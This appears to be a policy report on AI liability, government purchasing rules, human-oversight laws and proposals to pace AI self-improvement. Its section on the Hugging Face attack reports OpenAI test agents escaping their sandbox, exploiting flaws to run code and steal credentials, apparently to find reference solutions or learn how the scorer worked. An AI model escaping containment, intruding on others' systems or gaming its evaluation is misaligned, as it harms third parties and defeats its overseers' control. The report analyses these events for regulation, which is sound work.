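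Executives would remain personally liable even if their firm went bankrupt, but in Aguirre's scheme only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An executive who had commissioned a careful estimate of the 0.1 per cent risk and followed the usual procedures would probably not be liable. Aguirre concludes that liability is "not the right mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public" and wants regulation to take over. He values liability mainly because legislators could clarify it at once, without waiting for detailed technical standards.

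### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, where they spent about two and a half days. Hugging Face's investigators believe they were looking for the test's reference solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, which investigated separately, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents used two flaws in the software that processes uploaded datasets. One exposed passwords and other credentials, and the other let them run their own code on Hugging Face's machines.

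On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, in what is probably the first large test of a developer's liability for what autonomous agents do. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the suit makes two claims under existing state law. Under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

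The state's reasoning is closer to fault than to strict liability. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply could help a defendant accused of carelessness, since courts often compare a company's precautions with those of others in its industry, but it would be no defence under strict liability. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

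The penalties may be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named as defendants, and it says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recovered, it would be $88 million. The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. The state wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and is seeking a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models.

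The case also shows how much a victim may depend on the defendant for proof of causation. Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove whose system did the damage. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. If a developer kept quiet about an attack by its agents, a small company with poor records might learn only that someone had broken in.

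### Paying for near misses

Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets. Compensation for that would be trivial, and it would not reflect what 700 agents might have done inside a hospital network or a power company. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the American law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition.

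In the invented example, the firm could not pay $450 billion of the possible harm. At a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent, it therefore ignores $2.25 billion of expected harm a year. If a smaller accident of the same kind reached court about once in ten years, punitive damages of $22.5 billion each time would make the firm count that amount. The firm can pay damages of this size, so bankruptcy would not shield it from them. Together with the $0.25 billion it already counts, its expected yearly cost would be $2.5 billion, equal to the full expected harm, and it would not deploy the agent.

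The court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. If one expert put it at 0.05 per cent and another at 0.5 per cent, the damages would differ tenfold. The US Supreme Court has also held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so the court could award almost nothing in punitive damages over five datasets.

Heavy damages for near misses would also give companies a reason to hide them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the suit, although it had told investigators of more than 80. If outsiders can sue only over incidents they know about, a company that reports a third of them faces a third of the damages. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report incidents, with penalties for not reporting that exceed the damages a company would avoid.

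### Bills in Congress and the European rule

The draft SAFE AI Act, which a Republican and two Democrats in the House of Representatives released at the start of December 2026, has a clause that fits the July attack. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the clause would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would affect agents far more than tools, because a system that only answers questions takes few actions against anyone. A court would also not need to define autonomy, since it could look at what the model did instead of what it might be able to do.

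The word "unintended" would still cause disputes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it prompted the models in the July test "to pursue advanced exploitation", so the company intended the hacking but not the target. If a customer deliberately pointed an agent at a victim, the developer would say that the customer had intended the action.

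Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors say that states could adopt stronger protections, so a state could add strict liability of its own.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI. Its definition of a product covers systems that make predictions or recommendations as well as those that act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, so it has no safe harbour for tools. It could still favour them through its rules on defective design, under which the victim has to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. For many agents, the obvious alternative is the same model with a person approving its actions. The developer would argue that customers would not buy such a slow product, and the jury would have to decide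 whether the competitiveness gap made the alternative unreasonable. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would make this easier for victims by not requiring them to prove an alternative where a design is "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

However, product liability fits the July attack poorly because it mainly covers goods that companies supply to others, and the agents ran mostly on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. Aguirre's scheme would apply to such a model because it covers creating and operating a system as well as selling it.

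Other liability proposals reward something besides passive design. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from lawsuits if they disclose how they trained their models and what specifications they gave them, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The maker of an agent could earn that shield as easily as the maker of a chatbot. Aguirre would eventually let compliance with safety regulation serve as a safe harbour. By contrast, Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies remain liable for harm even when they have followed the safety rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei's version gives developers a reason to fix dangers that the regulator has not noticed, but it leaves them less certain about their liability than Aguirre's does.

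The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from defects, even without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm once the victim shows that this is likely. The directive does not distinguish agents from tools. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

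### Proving that a system is passive

OpenAI supplied both the model and the test in which the July attack began, so California does not have to establish who turned the model into an agent. A later case may depend on that question, for example if a developer sells a question-answering model, a shop puts it in a loop, and the resulting agent publishes card details.

Under Aguirre's scheme, the victims would have an example of the modification to show the court, and the developer could keep its safe harbour only by showing that the modification was more than modest. Both sides could present evidence on how long the loop took to write, what it cost and whether the developer's own instructions explained how to write it. The developers of most leading models would probably lose, because they publish guides to building agents.

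Scaffolds also improve after a model goes on sale. An auditor might approve a model as passive in March, and by September a new scaffold might let the same model work alone for hours. If the court judges the model by the scaffolds available in March, the safe harbour protects something that has become an agent, but if it uses September's scaffolds, developers cannot rely on the approval and have less reason to seek it. Approvals that expired after a few months would help with models that customers use through the developer's servers, but not with models people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them.

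The AI LEAD Act would put more responsibility on the customer. A company that deploys an AI product is liable if it makes a "substantial modification" that the developer did not authorise. A developer could then forbid agent loops in its terms of use while selling a form of access that makes them easy to build. The shop would be liable, and it might not be able to pay $10 million. Blackburn's draft would hold developer and customer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm, which gives victims a better chance of payment.

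A legislature could instead grant the safe harbour to developers that take reasonable steps to keep customers from building agents, such as closing accounts whose requests arrive too fast for a person to have typed them. Courts would then have to decide whether a developer had been careless, which strict liability was meant to avoid. But this would be easier than working out why a neural network leaked the card details, because a court could rely largely on the developer's access records.

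## Buying rules and laws that require a person to decide

A developer cannot easily stop a customer from turning a chatbot into an agent, but the customer can choose not to. An organisation can refuse to connect agents to its computers, and a legislature can forbid employers or lenders from leaving certain decisions to software. These rules restrict how people use AI rather than the models themselves. The British government proposed this as a general approach in 2022, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

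### Three chat products for the Senate

In March 2026 the US Senate's sergeant at arms, whose office runs the chamber's computer systems, approved three AI products for use with Senate data: Microsoft's Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. Permissions from 2023 had covered only research and non-sensitive data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. The office has not authorised agents such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026). Its rules also bar AI platforms from accessing Senate drives, shared folders or email on their own. A staff member can paste a constituent's letter into ChatGPT and ask for a reply, but must copy the reply into an email and send it herself.

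In practice this is a tool-only rule, although the Senate does not seem to have intended one. The memo, which 404 Media published in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, does not ban agents but leaves them off the approved list. A staffer told NPR that the office was vetting advanced tools for specific uses. The memo also left out Claude's ordinary chatbot while Anthropic was in dispute with the Trump administration, as Lee noted in *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* (2026). Politics cannot explain why Codex is missing, though, because ChatGPT, which has the same maker, was approved. The Senate committee that oversees the office gave data security as the reason for its policies.

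The rule is easy to enforce because the Senate controls its own accounts and connections. An agent cannot read Senate email unless someone gives it access, so the sergeant at arms does not have to catch violators one by one. Individual offices are harder to supervise. Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, has described an "AI staffer" called Albert that does research for his office. The office did not tell NPR what software runs Albert or whether it complies with the rules.

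Daniel Schuman, who runs a think tank on government institutions, told NPR that the sergeant at arms has an incentive "to put the brakes on most things" because he would take the blame if something went wrong. The two firms selling coding assistants had the opposite incentive, since each lost customers by being careful. An official who answers for accidents and gains little from faster work may keep to tool-like AI even if no law requires it. But senators feel the delay, and Moreno hopes for looser rules next year. Schuman thinks Senate leaders could speed up approval just by asking. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, calls the security argument a pretext, since large companies already use agents around sensitive customer data. The House of Representatives permits products from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in specified situations.

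### How much a public buyer can change

If 7,000 Senate employees each had a licence worth $50 a month, the Senate's suppliers would receive $4.2 million a year, or about 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue. No company would redesign its main product for that. The federal government as a whole is a much larger customer. The Government Accountability Office puts its spending on information technology at over $100 billion a year, which is roughly 2 per cent of the world total.

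Even that figure overstates the government's financial influence over AI companies. FedScoop reports that several developers offer federal agencies a year's access for $1 or less. A developer charging $1 has almost no revenue to lose if the agency cancels, and it presumably hopes to sell the agency more later. The government's leverage comes from those possible sales and from the reputation a federal contract brings.

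The Senate's suppliers seem to have changed the settings of existing products rather than built new ones. Copilot Chat runs in a separate government cloud and uses only the Senate data that a person puts into a prompt. Microsoft also sells a version of Copilot that can search a customer's email and files, so the Senate chose the more limited of the existing versions. A buyer who wants a design that nobody sells has to cover the cost of developing it. If a compositional system cost $200 million to build and earned its maker 50 cents on each dollar of sales, public buyers would have to commit to $400 million of purchases before a firm could expect to break even.

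The federal government already uses purchasing to influence models, but not to limit their autonomy. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) lists the instruments that remain after the November elections, including a White House memorandum on buying AI, another on "unbiased AI", and a contract clause for large language models from the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies. The "unbiased AI" memorandum concerns the accuracy and political neutrality of a model's answers. A companion memorandum from April 2025, on how agencies use AI, comes closer to a rule on autonomy. It requires suitable human oversight when an AI system's output is the principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver, but the rule does not prevent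 agencies from buying agents. The president can keep all these instruments without Congress, and a later president could withdraw them as easily.

The government is often the only lawful customer for weapons, so it could insist on almost any design. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets, so a person need not approve each strike. Senior officials have to review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

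The same department has also pushed suppliers to accept fewer limits on the use of their models. In early 2026 it wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Campaigners who want governments to buy only tool-like systems may find that a government wants fewer limits instead.

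In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it American policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but the act sets no penalty. A 2023 bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. Neither text would prevent AI from sorting the warnings that reach the president, and a president with a few minutes to decide would depend heavily on that sorting.

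### Decisions that software may not make alone

Laws that reserve a decision for a person also bind private companies. Three of them differ widely in penalties and starting dates.

| Rule | Decisions or systems covered | Penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | May 2018 |
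| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | "High-risk" AI systems | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system |
| California's SB 947 | Firing and disciplining employees | $500 per violation, plus whatever a court awards | July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made entirely by software. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law permits it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand that a human review the case. A bank relying on them can therefore let software refuse loans and pay for human review only when a customer asks for it.

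The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the scope of the right in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German agency that supplies lenders with credit scores. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. SCHUFA's system was tool-like in design, but the law can treat a tool's output as the decision if the people who receive it nearly always follow it.

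California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, similarly forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds misleading. The employer also has to tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed the decision. The law does not define "primarily".

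Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", according to his office. In 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version that would have covered hiring, promotion, job assignments and independent contractors. He objected that it required businesses to give notice when using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. A separate California law, AB 1979, bars clinics and hospitals from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

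The compliance condition shows how much SB 947 depends on detection. If a proper review takes two hours of a manager's time and costs $100, a $500 penalty deters an employer from skipping it only if the chance of punishment exceeds 20 per cent. If the review takes a day and costs $400, the chance has to exceed 80 per cent. The burden of proof makes violations easier to punish. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the review and notice rules, so an employer with no record of a review would struggle to defend itself. Public prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal fees. A union contract can waive the protections if it does so explicitly and meets certain other conditions.

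### What "meaningful" involvement requires

Each of these rules would be worthless if an employee could satisfy it just by clicking "approve". In guidelines on Article 22, finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities count human involvement only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this test to drivers Uber had removed from its service for alleged fraud. Uber said employees had examined the cases, but the court found that their role had been little more than symbolic.

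Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. Overseers also need to be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with suitable training and authority. For some uses of facial recognition and similar systems, two people have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

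All these rules describe what the reviewer must be able to do, but none limits how many cases she handles or requires evidence that she finds mistakes. Suppose a California manager receives 120 recommendations for dismissal or discipline a day. She has the authority to reject any of them and can open every personnel file, but she has only four minutes for each. A court would have to decide whether her review counted as corroboration. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues accept that people are likely to end up rubber-stamping an AI system's suggestions, and expect firms to prevent this through training and internal procedures. Microsoft, which sells both AI assistants and agents, funded the research.

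### Whether reviewers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people generally cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to the employee who had the final word. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

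Later experiments mostly support his doubts. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) gave AI recommendations on hiring or lending to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the system was severely biased, they chose the group it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time.

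Training reviewers may not be enough. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the doctors given only sound advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the errors lowered scores on each by about 28 points, so the doctors resisted some of the bad advice but far from all of it.

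How much work it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag errors, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. California's law could have the same effect. A manager who rejects the software's recommendation may have to assemble her own case against the employee, while one who agrees only needs something in the file that supports it.

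These experiments were short and tested people on single recommendations, so they may not predict how an experienced manager behaves when she knows the employee. They also did not test oversight of agents, on which Anthropic's 2026 data from actual use of Claude Code provide some evidence. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and begun watching for trouble. The data do not measure how many mistakes either method caught, but a law requiring approval of each step would push people back to a way of working that they tend to abandon with practice.

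Human involvement does help in some conditions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This matches the earlier calculation of when a reviewer improves the result.

A regulator could test reviewers instead of describing what they should be like. Airports insert images of fictional weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. An employer or bank could similarly insert known errors among the software's recommendations and record how many its reviewers caught and how many sound recommendations they wrongly rejected. The regulator could then define "meaningful" review as a minimum catch rate. Neither the European nor the Californian law requires such a test. The test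 would work for errors that somebody thinks to plant, but it would give little assurance that reviewers would catch a rare disaster nobody has imagined.

### Agents under the AI Act

European legislators proposed the AI Act in 2021, before companies were selling agents based on language models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act rests on assumptions that do not hold for agents. The Act assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, a fairly stable level of risk, and separate people responsible for building and using it. An agent adapts as it works, calls on outside tools and may combine the products of several companies, none of which knows everything the others know about the agent's weaknesses.

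Most agents fall within the Act's definition of an AI system, but most of its detailed obligations, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its maker intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Claude ran a small office vending machine at Anthropic as an experiment. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. An agent that runs a shop is probably not high-risk, no matter how long it operates unsupervised, while a simple program that ranks job applicants probably is.

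The coding agent that repaired the online shop would probably escape Article 14 for the same reason. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, and the voluntary code of practice for those models includes measures against misuse. But these duties do not require a person to approve what an agent does.

Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's oversight provisions poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. A stop button helps only if someone notices the problem in time. An agent that sends 500 supplier orders in an hour may have done the damage before its overseer reads the first one. Article 14 partly addresses this by requiring oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Under that standard, the maker of a high-risk agent could argue that spot checks are enough, or a regulator could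 demand approval before each consequential action.

The Act therefore does not require tool-like AI even where Article 14 applies. Besides providing for fines, it lets national authorities order a company to withdraw a system that does not comply.

### A bill that would admit agents

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. It would let agents act for consumers but make them answerable to those consumers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents. The draft covers "custodial user agents", software that a person expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. Platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to give these agents access on fair terms. A shopper could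 send her own agent to buy from Amazon instead of using Amazon's Alexa, and if she did use Alexa, it would have to put her interests ahead of Amazon's.

Providers would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. An agent would have to follow the user's instructions, protect her data and keep real-time records of its actions for her. It could pass its authority to another agent only with her express permission, which she could revoke. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) compares these obligations to those of a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in another person's interest.

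The consumer sets the limits in advance and can check the record afterwards, but she need not approve each purchase. This is faster than a review rule and does not rely on a tired person to spot one bad order among hundreds. The protection depends on the agent keeping to its limits. Goodman warns that keeping agents faithful, and verifying that they have been, is a very hard technical problem, and that even a cooperative provider may not fully control its agents.

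Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets these duties, and a certified provider would start any legal dispute with a presumption in its favour. This resembles one of Aguirre's safe harbours, but it would reward compliant agents rather than passive systems. The draft would also make agents more useful by opening the largest platforms to them. An assistant that only recommended products would gain much less from that access. If Congress passed both the draft and a law favouring passive systems, the two would give companies conflicting incentives.

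## Rules that would keep people in AI research

Senator Warner's draft would let AI agents shop on people's behalf as long as they follow instructions, but for AI research, politicians have proposed keeping AI in an assisting role even where it could work faster alone. In November 2026 California's governor published a plan that would let the state limit how much AI research a company hands over to AI systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then asked Congress to make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and three members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would require certain levels of human oversight.

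### Why AI research came first

An agent that does AI research faster helps produce a better agent, which speeds up later research, whereas an agent that repairs a shop's software faster only saves the shop some money. If this recursive self-improvement ran unchecked, people would have less and less time to test each model before it began work on its successor. Supporters of keeping people in AI research therefore want the delay that rules on human involvement are usually written to limit.

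They also have some evidence that the loop has started. METR attributed most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace to the company's own AI. On 10 November Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy at which AI substantially accelerates AI development, according to The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath*. The company based this on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on any model in use.

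Over 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed a letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divide the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be very risky, and the ability to slow it down is a good response. They favour preparing now with policies that do little harm if the fears prove exaggerated. If full automation is far off, banning it does little harm because no company can do it yet. Limits would do more harm if automation were near but not dangerous, because they would delay new medicines and other benefits.

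Limits on research also don't affect existing products. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today. This makes such a limit easier to defend to voters than a compute cap that would take models off the market.

### California's cap on research computing

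Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write safety recommendations in September, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' computers. Two years earlier he vetoed a bill with some of the same measures, including outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies worked with four outside experts, and Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November.

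According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the plan would require companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share, which would give officials a number to check. The governor's announcement, carried by Random Lengths News, refers more broadly to capping the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement.

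The share of a company's chips used for automated research depends on what the state counts. Suppose a company has a million chips and 30,000 research agents, each using four chips. The agents use 120,000 chips, or 12 per cent of the total. But they also launch experiments, such as training small test models, which might use another 300,000 chips. If the state includes these, the share is 42 per cent. A cap of 20 per cent would not affect the company on the narrow count, but on the broad count it would have to cut its automated research by more than half. The broad count is closer to what the state wants to limit, but a company could lower it by having an employee start each experiment.

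Separating research from products is also difficult because both run on the same kinds of chip. An inspector could start with the accounts, since customers and staff send requests by different routes. But that would not settle whether an agent is doing research or product work when it rewrites Anthropic's software so that Claude needs fewer chips to answer customers. The work improves a product, frees chips for experiments and makes the research agents cheaper to run. Wiblin warns that the law must define AI research so that companies can't evade the rules by relabeling their work. One solution would be to count all internal use of AI as research unless the company proves otherwise, though this would by default include the agent that handles its payroll.

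A cap on the share would also let companies do very different amounts of research. At 20 per cent, the company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, while a new company with 50,000 chips and few customers could use 10,000. The larger company could also raise its limit by renting extra chips to serve customers. A cap on the total number of chips used for research would avoid this.

The cap would keep people in AI research by making AI labour scarce, so companies would still need staff for the rest of the work. It would not by itself put people in charge, because an AI system could run a whole project alone if the project fitted under the limit.

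Officials would also have to trust the companies' figures or find someone to check them. California would license independent evaluators for this kind of work and give them access to the people and information they need. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts therefore suggest the state might assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire them. They would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may know which projects a company has relabelled.

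Reports on automation could be useful even if no state imposed a cap. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes confidential quarterly reports to the federal government, with figures that auditors can check and an account of how people oversee the automated work. Companies would also have to report any important change within four business days. These updates matter because a quarterly report could be badly out of date if research sped up as much as supporters of a cap fear.

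### Amodei's waiting period

In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei proposed that companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he would allow narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests. His other principles include mandatory risk assessments, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators inside companies.

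Anthropic is trying a shorter version itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it does not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Security and safety researchers may use the model during the wait if the company has found it safe for internal use.

A waiting period slows the loop but doesn't stop the research, because the company can keep using its previous model. Suppose each new model takes 12 months of work at the pace the company had before it finished Model 1, and each model doubles the pace once the company may use it. These invented figures describe very fast progress and assume the company never runs short of chips.

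| | Months after Model 1, no wait | Months after Model 1, 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Model 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Model 4 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Model 5 | 11.25 | 16.5 |
| Model 6 | 11.6 | 18 |

The first wait delays the company by only a month and a half, because it works for three months at half the pace it could have had. Anthropic's 14 days would delay Model 2 by a week. By Model 6, the 90-day waits have added up to more than six months of delay, but the company is still speeding up. It took seven and a half months to build Model 2 and one and a half to build Model 6, so it now finishes new models before the waits on earlier ones run out. A fixed wait would therefore not hold back a loop this fast, and the agency would have to use its power to extend the wait.

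Enforcing the wait would be easier than measuring California's share of computing. A regulator could check the company's server records to see who used a particular model during a certain period, instead of sorting all of the company's work into research and products. Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run on clusters with tightly restricted access, so fewer people and programs could use a new model unnoticed.

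The start of the period is less clear. Developers save copies of a model during training, and an unfinished copy may already be good enough to help with research. They also keep training a model after the main run, so a company could claim it had not finished. A law could address both problems by forbidding research use of any copy until the wait is over. The rule also needs a test for which models count. A company could improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, and Anthropic's rule depends on knowing when a model has advanced it.

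The exemption for safety work may be the largest gap. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer's critical blog post, notes that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work and has not committed to publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. Six METR researchers have had access similar to an employee's at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, so they could perhaps check how the model is used. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

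Amodei's proposal requires little human involvement. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. If Claude wrote all the code and chose all the experiments while one manager approved the final training run, a person would still have been involved. The wait and the compulsory risk assessment give researchers time and a reason to study a new model, but neither determines how much of the next model people design.

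### The draft SAFE AI Act and human oversight

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, comes closer to regulating AI research itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft includes limits on growth in capabilities or inputs, required levels of human oversight, and evaluators inside companies. The sponsors had published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments.

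Inputs such as chips and electricity are easier to measure than capabilities. A limit on a company's total inputs would also remove the need to separate research from products, although it would restrict both. A limit on capabilities would target the danger more directly, but a developer cannot know exactly how capable a model will be before training it, and so could break the rule by accident. The regulator would also need tests hard enough to measure the best models, and METR's time horizon measurements are already unreliable above 16 hours.

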